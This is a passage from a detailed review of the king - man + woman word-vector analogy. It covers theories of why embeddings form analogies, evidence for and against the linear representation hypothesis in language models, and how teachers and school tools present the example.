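Another problem for the theories based on PMI is that real word vectors contain far too few numbers to reproduce the whole table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They trained vectors of 200 numbers on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared them with direct compressions of several tables, each of which minimizes the total squared error.

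| Vectors | Accuracy on the Google set |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
| Compressed table of M* | 66.3% |
| Compressed PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Compressed PMI | 8.4% |

PMI does so badly because it heads towards minus infinity for words that hardly ever occur together. The compression spends most of its capacity on these extreme values, which say little about meaning. Karkada and colleagues therefore simplified word2vec's training objective instead, replacing it with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors. They also gave each word the same vector as a target and as a neighbour, and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. They proved that the simplified program compresses a different table, M*, which in its plainest form is

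$$
M^*(x, w) = \frac{P(x, w) - P(x)P(w)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P(x, w) + P(x)P(w)\right)}
$$

For a pair that occurs twice as often as chance predicts, M* is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). For a pair that never occurs, M* is -2, while PMI is minus infinity.

A table like M* is a sum of simple patterns, called eigenvectors, each of which gives every word one score. Karkada and colleagues worked out how the vectors change during training. Starting from tiny random values, the program learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, until it has used all the available dimensions. For a random start, one step of the argument is not yet rigorous. In Wikipedia text, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography.

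The offsets for a relation such as gender or verb tense draw mostly on a few strong patterns, plus many weak ones that differ from pair to pair. Karkada and colleagues found that these offsets look statistically like one shared vector with random noise added. Early in training the shared vector grows faster than the noise, but later the noise catches up. The researchers didn't prove that a relation must have a shared vector, but the vector's strength relative to the noise roughly predicted which relations would work well in analogies.

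They also noticed that analogy accuracy can stay high while the offsets get noisier. With more dimensions, the sum for France : Paris :: Japan : ? lands farther from "Tokyo", but it also lands farther from the competing words, and "Tokyo" is still the closest word. An analogy score is therefore a poor measure of parallel offsets, even in theory.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, address the question that the ratio derivation leaves open, why text should have matching ratios at all. They describe each word by a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal. With three attributes, the words sit on the corners of a cube, as in Rumelhart and Abrahamson's drawing of eight kinship terms. The key assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours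 independently of the others, so the probabilities multiply:

$$
\frac{P(x, w)}{P(x)P(w)} = \prod_{k=1}^{d} P^{(k)}\!\left(\alpha_x^{(k)},\ \alpha_w^{(k)}\right)
$$

Here α is 1 or -1 depending on whether the word has attribute k, and each factor P⁽ᵏ⁾ depends on that attribute alone. Man and woman differ in one attribute, and so do king and queen. Dividing one word's probability by the other's in each pair cancels every other factor, which leaves the same ratio for both pairs.

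Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Korchinski and colleagues proved that vectors made from this table give exact analogies once they have about as many dimensions as there are attributes, however strong or weak each attribute is. Without the logarithm, the result is much more fragile. In the table of invented counts, "she" would contribute 4 - 0.5 = 3.5 to woman minus man but only 2 - 0.25 = 1.75 to queen minus king. Korchinski and colleagues also found that taking the logarithm always gave higher accuracy on Wikipedia text.

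The model also explains a surprising result from 2020. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", from the training text, and the analogies still worked. In the model, the gender direction comes from how the whole vocabulary relates to masculine and feminine words, so removing the partners' co-occurrences changes only a tiny part of the table. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the removal on Wikipedia counts, and accuracy hardly fell. This is a problem for explanations, such as csPMI, that rely on how often the two partners occur together. In the model, analogies also survive random noise and the deletion of 85 per cent of the words.

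But the pure model predicts more regularity than real word vectors show. It puts the sum exactly on the fourth word, so the exclusion rule would make no difference, whereas the Google News vectors return "king" without the rule. The measured offsets are also far from parallel. Real words must therefore seriously violate the model's assumptions. Korchinski and colleagues point out that words like "bank" have several meanings and that some attributes make sense only for certain kinds of word. The model also gives no reason to expect a shared offset for relations like synonymy, where no single attribute changes from one word to its partner.

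### Months, years and other sequences

For concepts that vary gradually, the theory predicts curves instead of parallelograms. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often the names of two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. They proved that word vectors trained on such a pattern form a closed loop, whose largest component is a circle. Historical years form an open, rippling curve. The proof applies to word-embedding models with enough dimensions, but the predicted shapes also match vectors inside large language models.

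On a circle, the step from one month to the next keeps changing direction, so January to February points the opposite way from July to August. If one keeps only the circular component and spaces the months 30 degrees apart, with January at 0, January : February :: July : ? gives a point at 156 degrees. The nearest month is June, at 150 degrees, not August, at 210. The analogy fails even though the vectors represent the order of the months perfectly, because their regular arrangement doesn't place these four months in a parallelogram.

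### Exact solutions for how offsets align

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived the angle between two offsets throughout training for a simpler kind of network, which has two layers and no non-linear function and learns from labelled examples. The examples combine two yes-or-no concepts. The paper uses shape and colour, but gender and royalty would work the same way.

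The four averages then contain a shared gender part G and an interaction part I, which captures how gender differs between royals and commoners. Woman minus man is proportional to G - I and queen minus king to G + I. If G and I are at right angles, as the proof assumes, the cosine between the two offsets is

$$
\cos\theta = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{|I|^2}{|G|^2}
$$

The offsets are parallel when there is no interaction and at right angles when the interaction is as strong as the shared part. Because these offsets have equal length, the sum lands nearer to queen than to king when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees, which means ν < 1/3. The five-word example has a cosine of 0.2, so its ν is 2/3, twice the limit.

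Yang and colleagues proved that the final angle depends only on the ν of the inputs and the ν of the labels that the network learns to predict:

$$
\cos\theta_{\text{final}} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_{\text{inputs}}\,\nu_{\text{labels}}}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_{\text{inputs}}\,\nu_{\text{labels}}}}
$$

If either is zero, the offsets end up parallel, as earlier theories had predicted for trained networks in general. If both are 1/2, the final cosine between the offsets is 1/3, an angle of about 71 degrees. Offsets that are related but far from parallel can therefore be the normal result of complete training, and further training wouldn't make them more parallel.

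The exact solution assumes that the last layer is always perfectly adjusted to the one before it, and that the data are symmetrical between the two values of each concept. For deeper networks, Yang and colleagues proved that extra layers make the offsets more parallel. They also proved that two common non-linear functions make the offsets less parallel than they were just before the function was applied, and found evidence of this effect in the language model Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. Word2vec has no such function between its two layers, but it learns from neighbouring words instead of labels, so the law doesn't directly predict the angle between its gender offsets.

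## From word vectors to the linear representation hypothesis

Many papers on large language models cite the king example as early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the much broader claim that neural networks represent features as directions in their activation space. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a word is feminine or a text is in French. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can detect a feature by measuring a model's activations along one direction, and change the model's output by shifting them in that direction.

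### How the king example became a standard citation

Papers that cite the word-vector results usually move on to language models within a few sentences. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, begin with the directions in word2vec and GloVe, list similar findings in later models, and say that these results inspired the linear representation hypothesis. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites word embeddings and language models together as places where researchers have observed linear representations. Lee and colleagues open their survey with king, queen, man and woman. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, credit Mikolov and his co-authors with introducing the hypothesis itself.

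Crediting Mikolov and his co-authors with the linear representation hypothesis is a little generous. They came close in 2013, when they suggested that non-linear networks tend toward a linear structure. But using Google Scholar, Lee and colleagues found no paper that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" between 2007 and 2022, and the few earlier uses meant something else. A 1976 paper, for instance, used it for the idea that people picture numbers along a line.

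The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" is popular today because of *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). The paper states the hypothesis in general terms and gives "word embeddings have a gender direction" as an example of a casual remark that already makes strong claims about how networks represent things. A page of study notes on the paper, also titled *Toy Models of Superposition*, illustrates the hypothesis with king - man + woman.

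Lee and colleagues found two papers that used the term in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, for a total of 612 with the three early ones. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify a method that only works if features are directions. In such a paper, the only evidence for the hypothesis may include a citation of the king example.

### The strong and weak forms

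In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised, a network's activation h is a sum of feature directions:

$$
h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i
$$

W_i is the direction for feature i, x_i is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant. If gender were one of these features and nothing else differed, queen minus king and woman minus man would both be multiples of the same W_i. The sum can contain far more features than the activation has numbers, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues named this superposition.

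The hypothesis doesn't specify how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, and a weak form, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form. The weak form is very hard to refute, because its defenders can reply to any counterexample that the feature isn't one the hypothesis covers. Even a flawless king example would support only the weak form, and only for gender.

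### Three senses of "linear"

Researchers also mean different things by a linear representation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

| Sense | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | Pairs that differ only in the feature have parallel offsets | Queen minus king points the same way as woman minus man |
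| Measurement | A weighted sum of the activation's numbers gives the probability of the feature | One set of weights tells French contexts from Spanish ones |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the feature and leaves others alone | Adding a gender vector makes "queen" likelier than "king" without changing the language |

They prove that the three senses are connected in the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it has an output vector γ(y) for every word y. The probability of each word depends on the dot product of the two:

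$$
P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_w \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(w))}
$$

This is the same formula as in skip-gram, except that λ(x) represents a whole text instead of one word. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the denominators and leaves

$$
\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)
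$$

The offset between any two words, even unrelated ones like "teapot" and "gravel", therefore measures which of them is likelier. When the offsets for king and queen, man and woman, and other such pairs are parallel, the same direction measures gender for all of them, which connects the subspace sense to measurement.

Intervention means adding a vector u to λ(x), which changes the log of the probability ratio of "queen" to "king" by u · (γ(queen) - γ(king)). To leave other features unchanged, u must also be at right angles to their offsets, such as "roi" minus "king" for the change from English to French.

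Under this formula, the model's predictions don't determine the angles between its word vectors. Suppose two offsets are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If we multiply the first number of every γ by ten and divide the first number of every λ by ten, all the dot products, and so all the predictions, stay the same. But the offsets become (10, 0) and (10, 1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. The same argument applies to skip-gram, whose predictions depend only on dot products between its two sets of vectors. Any such change would keep exactly parallel offsets parallel, but it could alter an angle of 73 degrees.

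Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product between word vectors with one that should put independent features, such as gender and language, at right angles:

$$
\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^{\top}\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'
$$

Cov(γ), the covariance matrix of the output vectors, describes how they vary across the vocabulary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot.

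The king example bears only on the subspace sense, because it compares two offsets without using a probe or changing a model's output. It is also a poor test of that sense. The sum can miss "queen" when the offsets are parallel but differ in length, and under the exclusion rule it can return "queen" even if they are far from parallel.

### Word pairs in LLaMA 2

Park and colleagues tested the subspace sense directly on the output vectors of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. These differ from the vectors in the king example in several ways. Each has 4,096 numbers instead of 300. They come from the end of a transformer and were trained to predict the next word from everything before it. They correspond to word2vec's neighbour vectors (v′ in the skip-gram formula), whereas word2vec analogies normally use the other set (v).

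The researchers tested 27 relations. Most came from BATS, and the rest included four pairs of languages, such as English and French. For each relation they averaged the offsets of all word pairs but one, then checked how far the remaining pair's offset extended along that average. For comparison, they did the same with the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 relations, including gender, plurals and capitals, the true pairs lined up clearly better than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as bus and seats.

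This evidence is broader than one analogy, and it involves no search or exclusion rule. But some of the samples were very small, because the method works only for words that the model stores as single tokens. "Princess" is two tokens, "prin" and "cess", so it has no output vector. That left only 11 gender pairs and four pairs for pronouns like "he" and "his". Sixteen of the 27 relations are inflections or derivations, the two groups in which Fournier and colleagues had found the most consistent offsets in word2vec.

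Random pairs are also a weaker control than shuffled ones. Shuffling the pairs, so that "king" is matched with "actress", for example, wouldn't change the average offset. The result therefore shows that masculine and feminine words differ in a common direction on average, but not that "queen" in particular is the counterpart of "king".

The intervention experiment comes closest to the king example. Park and colleagues collected 15 openings after which LLaMA 2 predicts "king", such as "Long live the", and added increasing amounts of a gender vector to λ(x), the model's vector for the opening. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. The probability of "King" relative to "king" hardly changed, so the gender vector had little effect on capitalization.

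In this experiment, "queen" ranks above "king" with no words excluded from the vocabulary. However, the researchers could increase the strength until that happened, while king - man + woman allows only one step of fixed length. The target word also didn't always rank first. At a strength of 0.4, the most likely word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" was "woman", and "queen" was second.

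Park and colleagues also found that independent features were nearly at right angles under their new measure. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post by Lee and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, challenges what Park and colleagues concluded from this, because even random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The method is also limited to words with natural opposites, which a word like "animal" lacks. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to features without opposites in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

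### Othello

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a model of the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or any description of the board. The researchers trained small programs, called probes, to predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Non-linear probes did well, but linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, did badly, so the network seemed to be a counterexample to the hypothesis.

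Nanda and colleagues showed that the problem was the choice of feature. The earlier probes had tried to tell whether a square was black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether its disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent:

| Probe | Accuracy across the layers |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62 to 75% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63 to 99% |
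| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 91% at first, 99% or more from layer 4 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is right 62 per cent of the time, so the first probe initially did no better than this strategy.

A non-linear probe can work out a disc's colour from who owns the disc and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and -1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on black's turns and -1 on white's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is -1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and t, and no weighted sum equals their product.

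High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. The success of this vector arithmetic can be judged clearly because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal.

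*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 91 to 99.5 per cent. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. This is stronger evidence that the models represent the board than that they represent it linearly.

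The Othello case also shows how hard the weak form is to refute. After a linear probe fails, someone can always look for another feature on which it succeeds. Here the successful intervention is a good reason to accept the new feature, but a researcher with only the probe results would have to worry that they had tried several definitions and kept the best.

### Facts that models often see together

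In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) ask why language models represent some relations linearly and not others. They studied 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city and the instrument a musician plays. Their definition of linear is looser than a constant offset. If s is the activation for "Miles Davis" partway through the model and o is the activation from which the model produces "trumpet", the relation is linear when one matrix W and one vector b give

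$$
o \approx W s + b
$$

for nearly every musician and instrument. The king arithmetic is the special case in which W changes nothing and b is the offset. In general, W can also rotate and stretch the vector, so a relation can pass this test even if its offsets point in many directions.

The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation. They then used these to edit the activation for one subject and checked whether the model gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits, called the causality score, correlated at 0.82 with how often a subject and its answer occurred together in the training text.

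Relations nearly always scored above 0.9 once their pairs had occurred together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 times on average for the model OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

Stars and their constellations are an exception. The pairs had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time after seeing a few examples, but its causality score was 44 per cent. A model can therefore get facts right without this kind of linear representation, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so.

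The correlation doesn't prove that occurring together is the cause. Subjects and objects that often occur together are also common individually, and the causality score also correlated with their separate frequencies, at 0.66 and 0.59. Chiang and colleagues found that word-vector analogies still worked after they removed every sentence containing both words of a pair. Doing the same to a language model's training text would help settle the question, but would require retraining the model.

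### Weekdays in a circle

If a model represented the days of the week along a single line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle instead, and do the same with the months. (The theory of word vectors trained on such sequences also predicts a loop.)

A two-dimensional representation is a counterexample only if it isn't just two separate features. A place's position on a map, for example, splits into latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore count a feature as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split this way because each coordinate limits the other, so a point at the far right must be halfway up. They changed the activations within the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and confirmed that the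 models use it to add days and months.

This refutes the strong form if "direction" means that every feature must have a line of its own. But the circle lies in a plane within the activation space, and Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in that looser sense.

They also reported that times of day shift the activation towards the previous or the next day, as if the circle were a continuous clock. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) retested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train, whereas pushing it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours.

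The activations in ordinary web text also formed seven clusters with nothing between them. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation mostly moved inwards or outwards along one day's spoke, not around the circle. The days therefore look more like seven features, each with its own direction and strength, than Engels and colleagues' account suggests, although the seven directions lie in one plane.

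Lee and colleagues list other counterexamples that don't involve calendars: recurrent networks that represent a token's position by the size of the activation, in layers like an onion's, and language models that represent numbers along a spiral when they add them. Together, these cases make the strong form of the hypothesis very hard to defend if it means one line per feature.

### What a testable claim has to specify

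Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can answer the question of whether the hypothesis is true until it is more specific. A claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. They count a feature f as linearly represented if some W and b satisfy

$$
\underset{x \sim D}{\text{mean}}\ \ell\big(W h(x) + b,\ f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon
$$

Here h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer for an input x from the data D, ℓ measures the error of the linear readout, and ε is the largest average error the researcher will accept. In the Othello network, the claim holds for "mine" but not for "black" at the same layer, for any reasonable ε.

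The feature needs a careful definition because researchers can use the same word for different things. Park and colleagues study gender as the difference between nouns like "king" and "queen", while researchers at Anthropic studied gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Finding a direction for one is not evidence of a direction for the other. The layer also matters, because Park and colleagues' proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a model. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem.

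They also distinguish whether a representation contains information from whether the model uses it. The formula above concerns the first, which a probe can establish. Showing that the model uses the information requires changing the representation and observing the matching change in the model's output, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello discs.

The 2013 claim about king and queen is that a recurrent network's word vectors contain gender as a difference between paired nouns. The claim covers only two pairs, man/woman and king/queen. The 2013 paper doesn't test whether moving a word vector along the gender difference changes which word the network predicts next.

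Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several hypotheses. In one, a feature is a displacement from one activation to another. In others, it is something a probe can read, one term in a sum of many features, or a subspace of one or more dimensions. The king example fits the first hypothesis.

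These claims require different mathematics even when a computer stores the same list of numbers for each. Stretching the activation space along some axis also stretches a displacement along that axis, while a probe has to shrink along it to keep giving the same readings. A displacement vector and a probe that are equal in one description of a model can therefore differ in another description with identical predictions. Yao and colleagues also point out that none of these hypotheses includes a claim about angles, although much of the evidence for them consists of cosines.

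### Analogy as vector addition inside a transformer

In all the word-vector experiments, researchers did the adding and subtracting. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer would learn to do it by itself. They invented two sets of entities, usually ten in each. They linked the entities in the first set with random relations and gave the second set the same pattern. They trained the transformer on these links and on examples in which a special symbol, f, connected an entity to its counterpart in the other set. They then tested whether it could find a counterpart that the training data had left out.

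A small transformer first memorised the training examples, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later solved the analogies. By then the vectors of the two sets had lined up, so that adding one vector led from each entity to its counterpart:

$$
e_{\text{counterpart}} \approx e + f
$$

This is the parallelogram model, and here the network carries out the addition. Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs in pretrained language models, where the alignment developed from layer to layer instead of during training.

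The ability failed to appear when there were only 100 different relations or when a setting that keeps the network's weights small was too strong, and larger networks weren't reliably better. The two sets also match perfectly by design. Kings and queens don't correspond to men and women as neatly, which may be why the gender offsets in real word vectors are much less regular.

### The arithmetic on current models

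Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, assume that simple arithmetic like king - man + woman worked in early word vectors and has largely disappeared from modern ones. Both claims are doubtful, because the unrestricted sum didn't generally work in the early vectors, and recent embeddings still do well on BATS questions about inflections and derivations. Freenor and Alvarez's own experiments use whole sentences. For example, they learn a rotation that turns a sentence's embedding into that of its negation, then test it on new sentences in seven languages and three embedding models. The predicted and actual embeddings of negated sentences had an average cosine of 0.79. How good that result is depends on how close a sentence's embedding already is to that of its negation, the same problem that Linzen's baselines exposed in word analogies.

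Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran additive analogies without the exclusion rule, so the input sequences remained among the candidate answers. They began with small recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Shortened to three numbers, a typical question is 310 : 350 :: 217 : ?, and the answer is 257. The sequence nearest to the vector sum was correct 99.2 per cent of the time.

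Zhang and McCoy explain this by supposing that the network stores each digit together with its position and adds the results. Subtracting the vector for 310 from the vector for 350 then leaves only the change from 1 to 5 in second place, and adding that change to the vector for 217 gives the vector for 257. A sum of features without positions couldn't do this, because it would give 217 and 271 the same vector. They see this as a limitation of the linear representation hypothesis, at least in its simplest form.

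They also tested three current language models and three embedding models on sentences like "the linguist will see the student", again allowing the input sentences as answers. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the offsets between matching pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. That is well below 60 degrees, the angle under which the target ranks above b when the offsets are equally long. By comparison, the two gender offsets in Qwen3.5-0.8B are about 73 degrees apart.

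The sentence test is much easier than the king analogy, though. In a sentence analogy, both offsets come from replacing the same word with the same other word, such as "linguist" with "chef", in the same position of a fixed template. "Man" to "woman" and "king" to "queen" are different replacements, so the model would have to represent what they have in common. Zhang and McCoy's result is good evidence that these models build sentence vectors by adding up parts, but it doesn't show whether the vector for "queen" is itself a sum of parts such as royal and female.

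## Lessons that correct the example, and what learners conclude

Most people learn the king example from a lesson or a video and never see the research on it. A few teachers have tried to correct it, with varying accuracy. There is little evidence on what learners conclude from the original example or the corrected one.

### Huber's case against the example

In 2019 Florian Huber published an essay on the blog of the Netherlands eScience Center, an institute for research software, asking teachers to stop introducing word2vec with the king analogy. He had seen many courses and tutorials that left out the exclusion rule, which he calls "cheating", before he learned about it from an online course by HSE, a university in Moscow.

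His main objection is that the sum is closest to "king", with "queen" second. He cites Nissim and colleagues, who tested the Google News vectors, but he states the result as a fact about word2vec in general. In a side note he says he expects many other embeddings to have the same problem and that someone should test this. He also cites Finley and colleagues to show that gender is an exception among relations of meaning, which makes it a misleading standard example.

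Huber's third reason is weaker. He warns that researchers often tune a new embedding method to a benchmark and compare it with older methods tuned less carefully. That is a good reason to distrust rankings of embedding methods, but it is irrelevant to whether king - man + woman lands near queen.

Huber's essay recommends in one place that teachers stop using the example to introduce word2vec, and in another that they stop reducing word2vec to it. His evidence supports the second recommendation. A teacher could answer both of his main objections by showing the result without excluding the input words, and then a relation on which the method fails. Huber thinks word2vec works well for many purposes and urges readers to try an online calculator. Some of these calculators exclude the input words, so a reader who takes his advice may see "queen" come first and not understand his objection.

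### Rasa's slow and fast kings

Rasa's *Failing Word Analogies*, a lesson from a company that makes software for chatbots, goes further. It uses vectors from fastText, a successor to word2vec that can also build a word's vector from its letter sequences. The code leaves the input words in and prints cosine distances, which are 1 minus the cosine similarity, so smaller numbers mean closer words. Rasa compares the king sum with a deliberately silly one, king - slow + fast:

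| Word | Distance from king | From king - man + woman | From king - slow + fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.000 | 0.271 | 0.207 |
| kings | 0.245 | 0.459 | 0.384 |
| queen | 0.293 | 0.346 | 0.450 |
| prince | 0.350 | 0.607 | 0.488 |
| royal | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

Below these results, Rasa comments that king - man + woman seems farther from "queen" than king - slow + fast does. The printed figures show the opposite, 0.346 against 0.450. The comment would be true of distance from "king", so perhaps someone read the wrong row.

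A sound objection was available in the same output. "Queen" is closer to plain "king" (0.293) than to the sum (0.346), so the arithmetic moves away from "queen". But it also moves away from the other words near "king", and the slow-fast sum helps explain why. If o is the offset added to king, then

$$
\cos(x,\ \text{king} + o) = \frac{x \cdot \text{king} + x \cdot o}{|x|\,|\text{king} + o|}
$$

When the offset is unrelated to the word x, the term x · o is close to zero. The numerator then barely changes while the sum gets longer, so every word near king loses roughly the same share of its similarity. With slow and fast, "kings" keeps 82 per cent of its similarity to king, "prince" 79 per cent and "queen" 78 per cent, and the six nearest words stay in the same order.

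With the gender offset, "queen" keeps 93 per cent of its similarity, "kings" 72 per cent and "prince" only 60 per cent. As a result, "queen" overtakes "kings" and ranks second, behind "king". Under the exclusion rule, the gender sum would return "queen" and the slow-fast sum "kings".

Rasa ran a useful control experiment but misreported the result. The lesson concludes that it is "safe to say that word analogies do not hold". Two sums about one word couldn't establish that, even if both had failed. The lesson then asks students to "confirm" that analogies also fail for models like BERT, which gives them the answer before they run the test. To Rasa's credit, the lesson prints every distance, so a careful student can catch the mistake.

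### A textbook caveat

Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* corrects the example more carefully. In the August 2025 draft of the chapter *Embeddings*, they write that king - man + woman gives a vector close to queen. On the next page they explain that the closest word is usually one of the three input words or another form of one, such as "potatoes" for "potato", and that a program must exclude these. (Standard code doesn't exclude the other forms.) They add that the method works much better for some relations than for others.

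The following section, on bias, gives "queen" as the closest word to king - man + woman without repeating the caveat, and uses this to introduce the homemaker analogy. A student who reads only that section will therefore learn the stronger claim. Similarly, someone else's notes on Sanderson's video omit his "kind of."

### Tests with pupils

*Interactive Visualizations of Word Embeddings for K-12 Students* (Bandyopadhyay, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser-based demonstration for schools. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of its developers. The program plots words as points in three dimensions. The gender and age axes are each averaged from several word pairs, and the third axis shows how far a word is from the general idea of a person. When a pupil enters king - man + woman, the program marks the sum in pink and the closest word other than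 the input words in green. It also draws arrows from man to king and from woman to the sum.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write that pupils can rotate the picture to confirm that the two arrows are parallel. But the arrows could not be anything else:

$$
(\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman}) - \text{woman} = \text{king} - \text{man}
$$

Unrelated words such as "teapot", "gravel" and "Tuesday" would also produce parallel arrows. The gap between the pink and green points is the informative part of the picture, but even that can mislead. For girl : princess :: woman : ?, the program returns "prince", although "queen" looks much closer to the sum on the screen. The developers explain that "prince" may be closer in the hundreds of dimensions that the third axis combines.

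The developers tried the demonstration on three students, two at high school and one at university, all of whom could program but had never heard of word embeddings. All three understood the idea of analogy by vector arithmetic and liked the arrows. They had trouble writing their own analogies in the form A - B + C and preferred "A is to B as C is to D", so the developers changed the program to accept both. This was a useful check of the interface, but three students are too few to show how well the lesson works, and nobody asked them what they now believed about neural networks.

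The demonstration's failures may teach more than its successes. With these fastText vectors, man : woman :: stallion : ? doesn't give "mare", but uncle : aunt :: stallion : ? does. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues explain that "man" has several uses, which blur its vector, and suggest asking pupils to work out this explanation.

They also suggest using the program to discuss cultural bias. With uncle : aunt as the example pair, it matches "doctor" with "nurse", "strong" with "weak" and "hairy" with "hairless". The program can't return "doctor", "strong" or "hairy", so each answer may just be the nearest word left, even though the answers look like stereotypes. A teacher could check this by repeating the questions with an example pair with no obvious connection to gender, such as Rasa's slow : fast.

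Announcing the program in *new visualization tool and tutorial for word embeddings*, Touretzky (2022) advises teachers to start with Semantris, a word-association game from Google, and then ask how the game determines that two words are related. Pupils taught in this order learn about similarity before they see any arithmetic.

A larger test came from Texas. In 2025, Wiatrek, Verma and Martin, in *Word2Vec4Kids*, reported on an app that they had tried with 38 pupils aged 11 to 14. Each pupil had five to ten minutes with it. In one game, pupils chose among four answers to sums such as Athens - Greece + France, and the app then told them the right one. Afterwards they took a short quiz:

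| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All four multiple-choice questions correct | 44.5% of pupils |
| Average score | 2.87 out of 4 |
| Placed "cow" correctly on a chart of emotion words | 87% |
| Gave a sound reason for using word vectors instead of binary code | 42% |
| Left that question blank or didn't know | 55% |

Random guessing would average about 1.5 out of 4, so the pupils clearly knew some of the answers. How much of that they learned from the app is less certain. Wiatrek and colleagues didn't ask the same questions beforehand or use a comparison group, and the app had displayed the answers to two of the four questions. The pupils were also volunteers from a school that specialises in science and technology. The results are evidence that children can answer basic questions about word vectors after a few minutes, but they don't show whether the children believed that directions in the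 vector space have meanings.

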